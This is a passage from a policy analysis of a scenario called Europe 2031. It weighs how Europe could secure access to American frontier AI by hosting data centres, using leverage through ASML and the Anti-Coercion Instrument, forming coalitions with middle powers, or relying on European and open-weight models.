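| IEA projection for 2030, if AI uses 630 TWh at 60% load | 120 GW | 18 GW | 73% |

In the last row, 15 per cent comes to less than the 21 GW that companies already plan to build in Europe. Europe could reach the target without a grand bargain if the announced projects open on time. But the delays that keep the IEA's world total low would also affect Europe. The agency names Denmark and Finland among the places where planned projects far exceed what the grid can support.

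The target could therefore be anywhere from 18 to 55 GW. A percentage makes sense for negotiators, who care about Europe's weight relative to others, but grid operators need a number in gigawatts because they have to order transformers and power lines years ahead.

### What Europe could threaten

The case for the plan is that hosting so much compute would protect Europe. Europe 2031 says foreign companies and governments "will think twice" before restricting a continent's access if it owns a meaningful share of the world's AI compute. That claim is about ownership, however, and most of the new sites would have American owners.

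Suppose Amazon runs a 1 GW data centre near Paris that serves Claude, and the US government orders Anthropic to halve its service to Europe. The French government controls the land, the permits and the power line. Amazon owns the chips, and Anthropic holds the weights and the keys to use them. American law binds both companies even though the data centre is in France.

European law would also apply to the site, but it would not displace American laws on access to company data, such as the CLOUD Act, which CFG's *Special compute zones* discusses. In a passage quoted by Science|Business, the Commission writes that the "sovereign" services of American cloud companies "do not address the core sovereignty issues", because foreign laws still apply to them and the provider could still degrade or interrupt the service.

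France could switch off an American data centre on its territory. It could also seize the machines and run a Mistral model or an open-weight model on them, though it could then expect no more chips from Nvidia. But it could not make the site serve Claude. Its threat is to deprive the Americans of computing capacity, and the strength of that threat depends on how badly they need it.

By the scenario's figures, European customers account for about 24% of frontier AI use. Suppose Europe hosts 15% of capacity and relations break down completely, with Europe closing the sites and Washington cutting off European users. In a shortage, the rest of the world would then be better supplied than before, because the capacity available to it would rise from roughly 76% of the original total to 85%.

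On this measure, the threat works only if Europe hosts more computing than it uses. It might, because some of the capacity trains new models instead of serving customers. If only half of it serves customers, European users take up 12 units, everybody else has 88, and a break leaves the others with 85. At 15 per cent, the result therefore depends on how the Americans divide their computing between training and serving customers. The longer-term goal of about 25 per cent, in line with Europe's share of the world economy, would slightly exceed the 24 units that European customers would use even if all the capacity served customers.

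*What compute on European soil might buy Europe* (2026), an analysis by the AI governance non-profit The Future Society, raises the possibility that some kinds of leverage appear only above a certain size. It treats the whole idea of trading hosting for access as unproven. Its open questions include whether foreign-owned compute gives enough leverage, whether Europe can act as one, and whether foreign involvement would deepen the dependence that the plan is meant to reduce.

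An American company with tens of billions of dollars invested in French data centres would lose that money even if computing elsewhere became more valuable, so it would have a strong reason to argue Europe's case in Washington. It is unclear how much that would help. In the scenario, the companies privately lobby against rationing and fail, although they have less at stake in Europe than they would under the plan. In reality, the US government was willing to take an American developer's newest product offline in June 2026.

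Only a few national governments would have the power to shut down the data centres. On present plans, France would have 37 per cent of Europe's AI compute by 2031, while Germany and Norway, which is not in the EU, would have 9 per cent each. If the United States cut off Estonia's access, Estonia would need France to close data centres on French soil on its behalf and accept the retaliation.

If Europeans will use American models anyway, hosting American data centres would give Europe some leverage, because it could switch off sites on its own territory but not those in Virginia. But hosting would also make it harder for Europe to end its dependence on American providers, because customers would connect their systems to the American clouds and the data centres would take up grid capacity that a European provider might have used.

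### Scarcity works both ways

Kaltheuner doubts that Washington would keep its promise when computing power runs short. In Europe 2031, the US government rations foreign access during a shortage as a routine decision rather than a betrayal. She thinks no legal guarantee can prevent such a decision. In her view, a promise "that holds only as long as it costs Washington nothing" is worthless.

The Future Society is more hopeful about shortages, arguing that a given share of compute probably provides more leverage in a tighter market. Both arguments are partly right. In a shortage, each gigawatt in Europe is worth more to the Americans, but so is each gigawatt of use that they can take away from Europeans. Which effect is larger depends on how much compute Europe hosts relative to how much it uses. When compute is plentiful, the companies are glad to have European customers, so a guarantee is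 hardly necessary.

Kaltheuner's objection is strong against a bare promise of access, but weaker against one backed by data centres that the United States would not want to lose. At 15 per cent, it isn't clear that losing them would matter enough to deter Washington. The authors' deterrence argument is more likely to hold at 25 per cent, but they do not expect Europe to reach that level by 2031.

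Europe would also need American consent long before the data centres gave it any leverage. Chip factories are already running near capacity, so a data centre in Europe would take chips from elsewhere. Europe 2031 estimates that the plan would lower the American share of world compute by about nine percentage points, or some 34 GW in 2031. Washington can prevent this by refusing export licences for the chips. The paper proposes using Europe's position in the supply chain to obtain the licences, in which case Europe's leverage would come from ASML, before any data centres were built.

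A better reason to think Washington might agree is that data-centre construction in the United States is running into limits on power and permits, so some capacity will have to go abroad. The main alternative to Europe is the Gulf. In arguments collected by The Future Society, supporters of the plan consider the Gulf states a poor choice because they have ties to Beijing and the region is unstable. American officials might therefore prefer Europe.

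Even so, Europe would be competing with the countries it wants as allies. Publicly announced projects of at least 1 GW total 4 GW in South Korea and 3.6 GW in Canada, both proposed as members of a coalition with Europe. Kaltheuner argues that under the plan, these countries would pool their bargaining power while competing for the same chips. She expects Europe to start behind on electricity prices, grid access and permits, and to compensate with tax breaks, weaker environmental rules and guaranteed power, as American states already do.

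Hosting data centres would have some benefits that do not depend on leverage. European engineers would learn to build and run very large data centres, and governments could tax some of the income. The tax revenue matters more if AI shifts income from wages to company profits, because a country without AI infrastructure would lose revenue. Tax breaks big enough to attract the data centres could cancel out much of the gain in revenue.

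### An assurance, a contract, a treaty or a copy of the weights

The guarantee could take several forms. The simplest is a public assurance from the US government, and the EU has already asked for one. Its most senior digital official, Roberto Viola, went to Washington in the summer of 2026 to sign the EU up to Pax Silica, an American initiative for a Western AI supply chain. According to *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears* (Reiners, 2026), his main request was guaranteed access to American chips and AI models. He did not get even an informal promise of access, only informal assurances that membership would not oblige the EU to copy American chip export controls.

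Reiners thinks Washington should give the guarantee for its own benefit. He considers European fears of a kill switch exaggerated, because the US government could coerce its allies in ways that do less damage to American companies. But the fears lead Europeans to look for other suppliers. The Trump administration used similar reasoning in 2025 when it relaxed controls on Nvidia chips for China to avoid losing the market to Huawei. An assurance would be easy to give and easy to withdraw, but a president who broke a public promise would at least have to explain why.

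A contract with the company can reserve capacity for European customers, which protects them in a commercial shortage but does little if the US government orders the company to cut them off. Host governments could strengthen the contract by stating in the data centre's permit what happens if service stops. For example, the state might gain the right to buy the chips at a fixed price after an interruption of more than 30 days. This would make the threat more credible, because governments would not have to devise a penalty during a crisis. But the company would charge for that risk or ask for a larger tax break.

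A treaty would bind the US government itself. A formal treaty needs two thirds of the senators voting to support it, which is hard to get, and a later president can abandon a less formal agreement. Trade agreements also tend to contain exceptions for national security. The June 2026 order rested on national security, as does the rationing rule in Europe 2031, so a treaty with a broad exception would not guarantee access in the cases that worry Europeans.

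An exemption in American law might protect Europe's access better than a diplomatic promise, because officials could not ignore it as easily. Congress could still repeal it. On 12 January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to American technology. If the Senate takes up the bill, Europe could ask for a clause that exempts allied countries.

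The most dependable guarantee against a sudden cut-off is a working copy of the model's weights in Europe, along with the software to run it and enough chips and trained staff under European control. Europe would also need the encryption keys, because an encrypted copy would be useless if its keys stayed in the United States. A hospital could then keep using the model after a cut-off, provided that whoever ran the model was willing to defy American law or had a licence that the US government could not revoke.

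The copy would become outdated sooner than the data centre that houses it. If developers release a new frontier model every few months, a copy that receives no updates falls behind within a year. This is acceptable for a hospital that mainly needs continuity, but less so for a bank that uses the model to defend itself against attackers with newer ones.

Developers and the US government have strong reasons to refuse such a deal. Moving model weights abroad might require an export licence, as it would have for the most advanced closed models under the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule. The Future Society warns that companies, or the governments that license them, might not allow frontier weights in European data centres unless security is good enough to stop adversaries from stealing them. Security that strong would probably also keep the host government out.

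Developers might more readily accept a smaller step, such as the secure enclaves The Future Society describes, in which auditors could examine a frontier model without the weights leaving the developer's control. Tens or a few hundred chips would probably be enough. Existing techniques can also prove that an answer came from the model the company says it is running, and they add only about 1 per cent to the computation. Enclaves would help Europe enforce its safety rules, but they wouldn't keep a model available after an American order.

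### What Europe is building

The EU is trying to build more data centres, but has not yet secured guaranteed access to frontier AI in exchange for hosting them. Its main legal project is the Cloud and AI Development Act, which the Commission proposed in early June 2026 to deliver the planned tripling of data-centre capacity, partly through faster permits. The European Parliament and the member states must agree on a text before the Act has legal force. In the provisions that Science|Business describes, American companies would not have to offer guaranteed access in return for faster permits.

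The Commission expects the expansion to cost €200 billion by 2036, with private investors paying most of it. Juijn replied that the large American cloud companies spend as much in one quarter of 2026. At that rate, their yearly spending is about forty times that of the expansion. He welcomed the faster permits but feared that the Act was "too little, too late".

Others see the construction rules as the best part of EU policy. ICLE, an American law and economics think tank, argued shortly before the proposal that the EU has "real leverage" in speeding up permits, expanding grids and increasing the electricity supply. It would rather the EU host capable providers than exclude companies because of their nationality.

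Kaltheuner objects that the Act's target does not specify what kind of data centre Europe needs. Ordinary cloud services run on different and much cheaper hardware than large AI models do. Europe could triple its capacity with machines for email, databases and web shops and still be unable to serve a frontier model to many users. A target for AI chips or AI data-centre power would be more useful for the hosting plan.

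The Commission is also preparing a voluntary agreement to speed up data centre construction. Despite growing concern about electricity use and the strain on power grids, the agreement will not impose new environmental commitments, according to a leaked draft reported in Euronews' *EU wants more data centres but won't force new green commitments* (2026). This fits Kaltheuner's prediction that Europe will accept weaker environmental conditions in exchange for data centres, although not adding new rules is milder than relaxing existing ones.

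The gigafactories have a different rationale. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission president, made them central to European AI policy in February 2025, alongside the €200 billion AI fund. Open Future's *Who Controls Europe’s AI Future?* (2026) divides that sum into a €150 billion pledge from a business initiative and a further €50 billion. In November 2026, von der Leyen said Europe plans seven gigafactories for about €30 billion, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (2026).

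Gigafactories would give European institutions more say over the machines than an Amazon data centre does, but they would give American developers little reason to fear losing access to Europe. They could serve as a reserve in a crisis, and The Future Society mentions keeping essential public services and defence systems running if foreign clouds or chips became unavailable. Gigafactories could do this only with models that Europe is free to run. Kaltheuner criticises the gigafactory programme for focusing on training frontier models with far too little money to compete.

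The 15 per cent target has meanwhile moved from fiction towards official policy. In September 2026, a group that included the Nobel-winning economist Philippe Aghion and the former EU commissioner Margrethe Vestager adopted it in a strategy for Europe, according to Stanciuc's *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner say Europe has one year …* (2026). On 30 November, the EU's special envoy for industrial AI, Jim Hagemann Snabe, presented von der Leyen with a blueprint containing the same target. The blueprint was due in March 2027, but Snabe delivered a first version early because AI was advancing so fast, according to EUbusiness' *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth* (2026).

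Both documents set the deadline at 2030, a year earlier than Europe 2031. Under the scenario's forecast, Europe would need 45 GW by then, and growth of 118 per cent a year. That looks out of reach, because Europe 2031 expects much of the additional capacity to open only in 2031, even if governments had made the decision in 2026. The blueprint is not binding, according to The News International's *EU unveils ‘industrial AI blueprint’ to lead global race* (2026), and the Commission has so far promised only to review it.

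Electricity supply will probably limit how many data centres Europe can build. A faster permit does not help a data centre that is waiting for a grid connection. Europe 2031 proposes looking for sites wherever power is available, particularly in the Nordic countries (hydropower), France (nuclear), and Spain and Portugal (solar). Data centres could also take over old industrial sites in Germany and Poland that have grid connections of around 1 GW. Reusing these sites could save years, but 55 GW would require dozens of them, and local residents may want the land and power for other uses.

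At the end of June 2026, Austria went further and urged the EU to explore hosting a developer, Anthropic (Abdullahi, 2026, *Austria Urges EU to Explore Hosting Anthropic After US AI Access Restrictions*). If that only means hosting data centres, it has the same weaknesses as the larger plan. Moving the company itself would be more effective, because Washington could no longer command it as a domestic company.

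To relocate to Europe, Anthropic would have to persuade its researchers to move and transfer its weights out of the United States, which the US government could treat as an export. It would still depend on American chips and cloud companies. A US government prepared to stop Anthropic from serving foreigners would also be very unlikely to let the company relocate. A European office with its own research staff is a more realistic aim, and would leave Europe with some useful expertise if the company later had to withdraw.

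## Bargaining with ASML, the single market and allied countries

Europe already has some leverage over Washington, whereas hosting data centres would provide it only after years of building. Leverage here means the ability to harm the other side's interests enough that it would rather grant access. Europe's comes from ASML, whose machines every advanced chip factory needs, and from the EU's market of 450 million people. Several allies also supply essential parts of AI hardware. The experts in the European Commission's forum considered these assets substantial but wanted a clear assessment of what Europe can do with them.

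### When a threat works

Whether a threat to withhold something works depends on how much the other side would lose, which side can bear its losses longer, and whether the other side believes the threat.

Suppose Washington gains 10 points from rationing AI, because American customers get the computing power that Europeans lose. Europe threatens a response that would cause the United States a 30-point loss. If Washington sees a one-in-four chance that Europe will follow through, the expected loss is 7.5 points and rationing is still worthwhile. It stops being worthwhile only when the chance rises above one in three. A milder threat of a 15-point loss would work better if Washington were 80 per cent sure that Europe would carry it out, since the expected loss would then be 12 points.

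Washington has reason to doubt Europe's largest threats, because those are also the ones that would hurt Europe most. Timing also matters: if Europe's losses start on the first day and America's start a year later, Europe will probably want to settle before the United States has lost much.

### What ASML could withhold

ASML's EUV machines print the patterns of the most advanced chips onto silicon wafers. A laser from the German company Trumpf hits tiny droplets of molten tin about 50,000 times a second, and the resulting plasma emits extreme ultraviolet light. Mirrors from Zeiss, also German, direct that light onto the wafer via a mask that carries the pattern. The older DUV machines use light with a wavelength about 14 times as long. The best of these, called immersion machines, use a film of water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image. Chinese factories use them to make fairly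 advanced chips by printing the same layer in several steps.

If ASML stopped delivering new machines, the installed ones would keep working. Europe 2031 has ASML making 85 EUV machines a year in 2028, and the accompanying compute forecast puts the total in existence at about 700 by 2031. At the 2028 rate, a year without deliveries would leave chipmakers with 700 machines instead of 785, or 11 per cent fewer. American AI companies would keep the chips they already had and grow more slowly, whereas a European company cut off from Claude would lose it the same day.

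Stopping maintenance would work faster, because it would affect all 700 machines. Chipmakers have their own technicians and stocks of spare parts, so production would not stop at once. But tin gradually dirties the mirror that collects the light, and parts of the light source wear out. Without replacements, a factory would have to strip some machines for parts to keep others running. Output would probably start to fall within months, though only ASML and its customers know how long the stocks would last. DUV machines are simpler and would probably keep working longer. Disabling machines remotely would be a cruder option for emergencies. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML can do this to its EUV machines in Taiwan.

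Taiwan also complicates this threat. In the scenario, the Commission proposes to restrict deliveries and maintenance for chip factories in Arizona. But most of the chips in American data centres come from TSMC's factories in Taiwan, which the measure would not affect. To hurt American AI quickly, Europe would have to stop servicing TSMC's machines in Taiwan. That would harm a democracy that had done nothing to Europe and cut Europe's own supply of Nvidia chips.

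### How American law reaches a Dutch machine

The US government can also stop ASML's production. The light source for ASML's EUV machines comes from Cymer, a San Diego manufacturer that ASML bought in 2013. ASML makes other modules in Connecticut and develops software for correcting chip patterns in Silicon Valley. Replacing these operations in Europe would probably take years. An American ban on these supplies would therefore cut off new machines for all chipmakers, including those that American AI companies depend on.

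The United States claims authority over ASML's machines under two export rules. The first covers foreign products with more than a set share of American content. For some machines going to advanced Chinese factories, Washington set that threshold at zero in October 2023, so any American part is enough. The second, the Foreign Direct Product Rule, covers goods made with American technology or software. Washington extended it to much more chipmaking equipment in December 2024, but exempted the Netherlands and Japan, which had their own export controls. Since 2022, American citizens have also needed a licence to support advanced chip factories in China, even if they work for a foreign company.

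The Netherlands has repeatedly tightened its controls under American pressure:

- Since 2019 it has withheld the licence that ASML would need to sell EUV machines to China.
- In September 2023 it began to require licences for the more advanced immersion DUV machines, and around the end of that year it partly revoked one that it had already granted.
- In September 2024 it extended the requirement to two older immersion models, which American rules already covered.
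- In April 2025 it added more equipment for measuring and inspecting chips.

The 2024 change let ASML apply to The Hague instead of Washington for its licences, but Washington had chosen which machines needed them. The Dutch government kept formal legal control but had much less say over the policy.

The MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress, would go further. It would target immersion DUV machines and support for equipment already in China, and give allies 150 days to align their own controls, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China’s Access* (2026). Up to $9 billion of ASML's sales are at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026).

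Dutch ministers have opposed the bill for months. By late June they were in Washington for the second time, according to NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026). In November, Stanciuc's *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (2026) reported that the government considers the bill's reach over ASML's sales in China unacceptable between partners. A week later, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the foreign trade minister, told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to". Quell's *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (2026) also reports his warning that ASML might be unable to do any business in China.

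The cabinet also took the matter to Brussels, according to DutchReview's *Dutch cabinet goes all in to block US law that threatens ASML*. *Jetten says Europe must decide 'our own economic future' on MATCH Act* (Stan, 2026) reported that Congress nevertheless put the MATCH Act into its annual defence bill in early December. Dutch ministers and members of parliament were still lobbying against the act with European allies, but the outcome increasingly seemed beyond their control, according to The Hague Insider's *Inside the Dutch lobby against the MATCH Act* (2026).

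In Europe 2031, the White House makes much the same demand in May 2028. Congress made the real one about a year and a half earlier. If the bill became law at the end of December 2026, the 150 days would run out at the end of May 2027.

The bill also shows that informal assurances offer little protection. American officials had told the EU informally that joining Pax Silica would not oblige it to copy US chip controls, but a few months later Congress was drafting a deadline for allies to copy them.

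### Who could hold out longer

In the scenario's 2031 ultimatum, Washington can outlast Europe because it has stockpiled EUV machines and maintenance skills. This is plausible, but the stockpile is a weak reason for it. Chips are the bottleneck in the scenario, and ASML cannot make machines fast enough. Storing machines unused would worsen the shortage, and any that were used would wear out without European parts. The maintenance skills are more plausible, since TSMC's engineers work with these machines every day.

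The difference in timing supports the claim better. American AI companies could run their existing data centres for years without a new EUV machine, whereas a Europe that had built its economy around AI agents would be in trouble within days of losing access to them. Europe would therefore probably give in before Washington did.

That argument depends on how heavily Europe relies on American AI in 2031. In June 2026 European companies lost access to Anthropic's newest models for less than three weeks and could fall back on older ones. An economy that uses AI mostly as an assistant can withstand a cut-off for much longer than one that relies on AI to run its logistics. Europe's bargaining position therefore weakens as its companies adopt American AI, unless Europe secures some guarantee first.

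The Centre for Future Generations recommends preparing responses milder than an embargo. Europe could limit access to joint research programmes, restrict the licensing of intellectual property, or attach conditions to maintenance and software updates. This fits the arithmetic above, since a smaller threat can be more effective if people believe it. Milder measures would also give customers less reason to look for substitutes. The think tank wants an EU solidarity fund to compensate chip companies for lost sales, because otherwise ASML and the Netherlands would pay for a benefit all of Europe enjoys.

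Washington now wants the Netherlands to impose stricter controls on ASML's exports to China. The EU could also offer these controls in exchange for guaranteed access to AI models. But Congress may believe it can get them by law without giving anything in return. China might also retaliate, and the EU depends on it for processed rare earths and other materials.

Some critics think Europe 2031 makes ASML look weaker than it is. In a comment on a critical essay by Sarah, a doctoral researcher in foreign policy, on the Effective Altruism Forum, pmanen argues that the story assumes a race, in which a middle power's market, skills and industry are worth little unless they lift it to the top. The story therefore treats ASML, the one company that both the United States and China need, as something for Washington to seize, when it could be Europe's strongest source of leverage. pmanen argues that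 in a world with several strong AI developers and no final winner, Europe could trade with both countries, since its relations with each are better than their relations with one another.

The MATCH Act is evidence against part of this. The United States is already pressuring ASML even though nobody is about to win outright, so the pressure isn't just a product of the story's framing. But pmanen's point is stronger against the final ultimatum. Washington would risk a break with its allies over ASML only if it thought a short lead over China would decide the future. If it expected China to catch up eventually, it would do better to pay the Dutch for their cooperation. The disagreement is about how much a lead of a year or so is worth.

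### The Anti-Coercion Instrument

The EU's main legal weapon against economic pressure is the Anti-Coercion Instrument, which has been in force since December 2023. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/2675 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) sets out the procedure:

1. The Commission examines the foreign measure, normally for no more than four months.
2. If it finds coercion, it asks the Council, where the member states' governments vote, to confirm this. The Council has eight weeks, which can normally stretch to ten, and decides by qualified majority.
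3. The Commission asks the foreign government to stop and offers talks. It normally has up to six months to assess whether countermeasures are justified.
4. The Commission proposes countermeasures, and a committee of member states votes on them, again by qualified majority. If there is no such majority in favour, the Commission may not adopt them.
5. The measures normally take effect within three months of adoption, which gives the other side a last chance to back down. In justified cases the Commission can skip the warning.

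The full procedure can take about 15 months, plus the committee's time. The June 2026 order against Anthropic lasted less than three weeks. Even the 150 days in the MATCH Act are too short, because the first two steps alone can take nearly six months. These are mostly upper limits, so the Commission can move faster, but it would have to start before the deadline began to run.

The permitted countermeasures include tariffs, limits on imports and exports, exclusion from public contracts, and restrictions on services, investment, intellectual property and access to financial markets. The EU may even restrict exports of goods subject to export control. In theory, a qualified majority could therefore limit ASML's sales against the will of the Dutch government, which normally decides on the company's export licences.

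Countermeasures must be proportionate and not exceed the injury to the EU, and the Commission must limit the damage to European companies. A complete ASML embargo in response to partial rationing would be hard to defend under these rules. But the list includes better options than the story's characters consider. A charge on American online advertising or limits on American banks would cost the United States money and, unlike tariffs on cloud services, would not affect the supply of AI.

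A more basic obstacle is the definition of coercion. To meet it, a foreign government must use or threaten a trade or investment measure to make the EU or a member state adopt, change or drop a particular act. The scenario's rationing rule may not qualify, because it reserves scarce computing power for Americans and their closest allies but does not clearly require Europe to do anything. The Commission could cite the licence criteria, which favour countries aligned with American security interests, as evidence of coercion, but Washington would call them an ordinary security test.

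The MATCH Act seems closer to meeting the definition, because it sets allies a deadline for changing their laws. But the EU must also consider whether the other country has a legitimate, internationally recognised concern and whether it first tried in good faith to settle the matter. Washington would cite Chinese military technology as its concern and years of talks with the Dutch government as its good-faith effort. The 2031 ultimatum, which demands control of ASML under threat of a cut-off, would be the clearest case.

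The EU has considered using the instrument several times but has not done so. France and others raised it during the tariff dispute of 2025, which ended in a trade deal. In January 2026 President Trump threatened tariffs on European countries that opposed his claim to Greenland, and Emmanuel Macron called for the EU to use the instrument. Trump withdrew the threat within days, probably more because of NATO talks and nervous investors than because of the instrument, since the procedure for using it had not been started.

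Zurstrassen and Schaupp (2026) conclude in *Europe needs new trade tools* that Europe already has the tool it needs against coercion, so the obstacle is political. Schaupp's longer paper for the Global Trade Policy Observatory (GTPO), *Putting a Price on Economic Coercion*, attributes part of the political problem to the voting procedure. It lists 27 cases of economic coercion against member states since 2016. The broadest affected seven countries, but a Council decision needs the support of 15, and 12 member states do not appear in the list. Governments that have suffered no harm must therefore vote to confront a foreign power on behalf of those that have.

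Schaupp proposes that the Commission alone should decide whether coercion has taken place, since that finding itself imposes no costs. Governments would keep control over countermeasures. The Commission is preparing a solidarity mechanism for states that face coercion or retaliation, which it planned to present in December 2026.

A cut-off from AI would be unusual in affecting nearly every member state. The June order covered all 27, and the scenario's rationing rule limits all except the Netherlands. Fear of Washington would still divide them, but they could hardly dismiss the cut-off as another country's problem.

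### The vote that should have passed

In Europe 2031, the countermeasures fail because six states vote against them and Italy abstains. Under the EU's actual rules, these seven states could not have blocked the countermeasures.

A qualified majority requires 55 per cent of the member states, or 15 of 27, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. An abstention has the same effect as a vote against. A proposal can therefore be blocked by any 13 states, or by at least four that together represent more than 35 per cent of the population.

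Eurostat estimates that the EU had about 450 million inhabitants in January 2025. Italy had 13.1 per cent of them, Poland 8.1, the Netherlands 4.0, the Baltic states together 1.4 and Ireland 1.2, for a total of 27.8 per cent. The other 20 states, with 72.2 per cent of the population, would have won the vote.

The story needs further defections that it does not mention:

| States not voting in favour | Number | Share of population | Result |
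|---|---|---|---|
| The seven in the story | 7 | 27.8% | Adopted |
| The seven, Romania and Czechia | 9 | 34.4% | Adopted |
| The seven, Romania, Czechia and Hungary | 10 | 36.5% | Blocked |
| The seven and Spain | 8 | 38.7% | Blocked |
| The seven and Germany | 8 | 46.3% | Blocked |
| The seven and the six smallest others | 13 | 30.8% | Blocked, with only 14 in favour |

Germany is the most plausible candidate. Its carmakers depend on exports to the United States, and the following year in the story, Washington uses car tariffs to force Berlin to accept a takeover. If Germany abstains, the failed vote is quite believable, so the mistake does little damage to the plot. But it does change the lesson, because the seven governments in the story cannot block the EU on their own and need either another large country or several smaller ones to join them. France and Germany together could probably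 have got the measures passed.

The Commission might still have hesitated to force a vote it could win. In a statement published by the Council of the EU (2023), it promised to seek solutions with "the widest possible support" among member states before adopting measures. If seven governments were unwilling, including ASML's own, the Commission would have had a reason to weaken the proposal.

### A coalition of middle powers

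Several countries are in a position similar to Europe's. In the epilogue of Europe 2031, Caroline proposes a coalition of eight countries, possibly with the Commission's support. The Centre for Future Generations lists slightly different partners for the EU, including India.

| Country | What it could bring | AI access under the scenario's rationing rule |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | EUV and DUV machines | Unrestricted |
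| Germany | Optics and lasers for ASML, a large industrial base | Capped |
| France | Nuclear power, Mistral | Capped |
| Norway | Hydropower and data centres | Capped |
| United Kingdom | Arm's chip designs, expertise in testing AI | Unrestricted |
| Canada | AI researchers, electricity | Unrestricted |
| Japan | Chipmaking chemicals, silicon wafers, equipment | Unrestricted |
| South Korea | High-bandwidth memory | Unrestricted |

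Pressure on Washington would take effect sooner if Japan and South Korea joined Europe. A lithography machine lasts for years, but a chip factory uses chemicals and wafers every day, and every advanced AI chip needs new memory. Two of the three companies that make high-bandwidth memory, SK Hynix and Samsung, are South Korean. If they stopped deliveries, the American company Micron could replace only part of the supply, and AI chip production would fall within weeks or months. Washington could not simply wait out this threat if it were combined with pressure through ASML.

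In July 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, Japan tried something similar against South Korea by tightening export controls on three chemicals that Korean chipmakers needed. South Korea responded by developing its own suppliers and buying elsewhere, and Japan lifted the controls in 2023. A supplier can therefore weaken its position by using it. Japan and South Korea are also both proposed members of the coalition, and they have recently used these tools against each other.

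A bigger problem, shown in the last column of the table, is that five of the eight countries have unrestricted access to American AI under the scenario's rule and would be risking it for Germany, France and Norway. Washington can break up a coalition like this by treating some members well. To prevent this, the members would have to commit while they all still faced the same risk. June 2026 was such a moment, because the order against Anthropic excluded British, Japanese and Canadian users as well as German ones.

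The agreements so far are much weaker than a promise to act together. The EU and Canada signed a memorandum on AI cooperation in December 2025, and Canada and Germany followed with a declaration on AI and "sovereign technology" in February 2026. Both mainly cover research, adoption and computing infrastructure. Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom were among the first to join Pax Silica, an initiative led by the United States. Membership could give them a say in American policy, but the initiative is poorly suited to organising resistance to that policy.

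If a foreign measure also hurts countries outside the EU, the EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument requires the Commission to consult or cooperate with them, which can include coordinating a response. The MATCH Act would be a good first case for this, because it addresses America's allies in general and Japan's Nikon, like ASML, makes immersion DUV machines. If the Dutch and Japanese governments gave the United States the same answer, it could not play them off against each other.

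Kaltheuner objects that the partners in the hosting plan would be competing for the same chips. The objection applies to the whole coalition, since a chip that goes to a site in Ontario cannot also go to Spain. A company can ask each government for an offer and take the largest tax break.

Caroline answers that the partners shared an interest nobody had seriously explored. The AI Office's experts likewise see cooperation with countries under similar constraints as a way to increase both capabilities and leverage. The partners would still compete for investment, but they can want the same rules. Canada and France, for example, may both want a large data centre, and both lose if Washington can cut off the centre's users at will.

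The partners could also reduce the rivalry by sharing some of the gains. They might agree to cap tax breaks, or to reserve part of their computing capacity for any member that loses access. A hospital in Lyon could then use machines in Ontario during a cut-off, if the operator had a model it was free to run. The promise would be credible only if companies outside the reach of American law owned most of that capacity.

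## Relying on European models, open-weight models and several suppliers

A company that loses access to an American model can carry on if it has another one that the US government cannot cut off. It could buy access from a European developer, run an open-weight model on machines in Europe, or spread its work over several suppliers. European companies can do all of this now, without a treaty or a new data centre, but the substitutes are weaker than the best American models.

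### How far behind the substitutes are

Epoch AI calculated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Its Capabilities Index combines the results of many benchmarks (standard tests) into one score. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150, and GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, scores about 158. For each day of the period, Epoch took the best open model available and found the last date on which the world's best model was not significantly better. It counted the time since that date as the gap.

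Epoch's use of "significantly" favours the open models. Because scores are uncertain, Epoch re-estimated them many times from random samples of the test results. It counted an open model as having caught up if the model scored higher in at least 5 per cent of the re-estimates. When Epoch instead required the open model to score higher outright, the gap grew to six months.

Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026 with a score of 151.6, shows why the rule matters. GPT-5 had scored 150 the previous August and Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 153.5 in November, so the frontier passed Kimi's score five to eight months before Kimi's release. But the margin of error on Kimi's score runs from 148 to 159, which includes GPT-5.5's score. The average gap of 8 points also supports the longer estimate, since Epoch AI puts the frontier's progress at 14 points a year, or 8 points in nearly seven months.

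The true gap may be larger still, because developers can train their models for tests whose questions are public. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found open models four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones. Closed developers also keep some of their best models unreleased, so comparisons of published models can understate the gap.

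A single test can be misleading. In August, the Chinese company Z.ai reported that its GLM-5.3 had beaten Claude Fable 5 on CyberGym, a test of how well models find known security flaws (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). Two months later, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models in overall cyber capabilities. This estimate covers only one field, but it is Epoch's newest, and a lag of six months seems a more sensible planning assumption than four.

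The leading open models in these comparisons are Chinese. Europe's best is Mistral Large 4, whose weights Mistral published at the end of October 2026. The table compares it with American and Chinese models, using results from Mistral, Nolan's *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* (2026) and the testing company Artificial Analysis.

| Test | Closed American model | Best Chinese open model listed | Mistral Large 4 |
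|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (general ability) | 65 (Claude Fable 5.2) | not given | 26 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (coding agents) | 60.9% (Claude Mythos 5.1) | 40% (GLM-5.3) | 41% |
| FrontierCode 2.0 (quality of code) | not given | 19.3% (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) | 19.7% |
| Artificial Analysis Cyber Index (finding and fixing flaws) | not given | 57% (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) | 51% |

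Mistral's score of 26 comes from a gallery of model designs (Raschka, 2026) and is for version 5.0 of the index, which gives equal weight to office work, coding, science and general knowledge. Large 4 did best in office work (40.6) and worst in science (13.0). The score for Claude Fable 5.2 dates from November, when version 5.0 was already in use, so the two scores are probably comparable. Scores from different versions are not comparable. In September, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led version 4.3 with 53 points each, according to an Artificial Analysis post copied by the newsletter The Code. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 led the open models.

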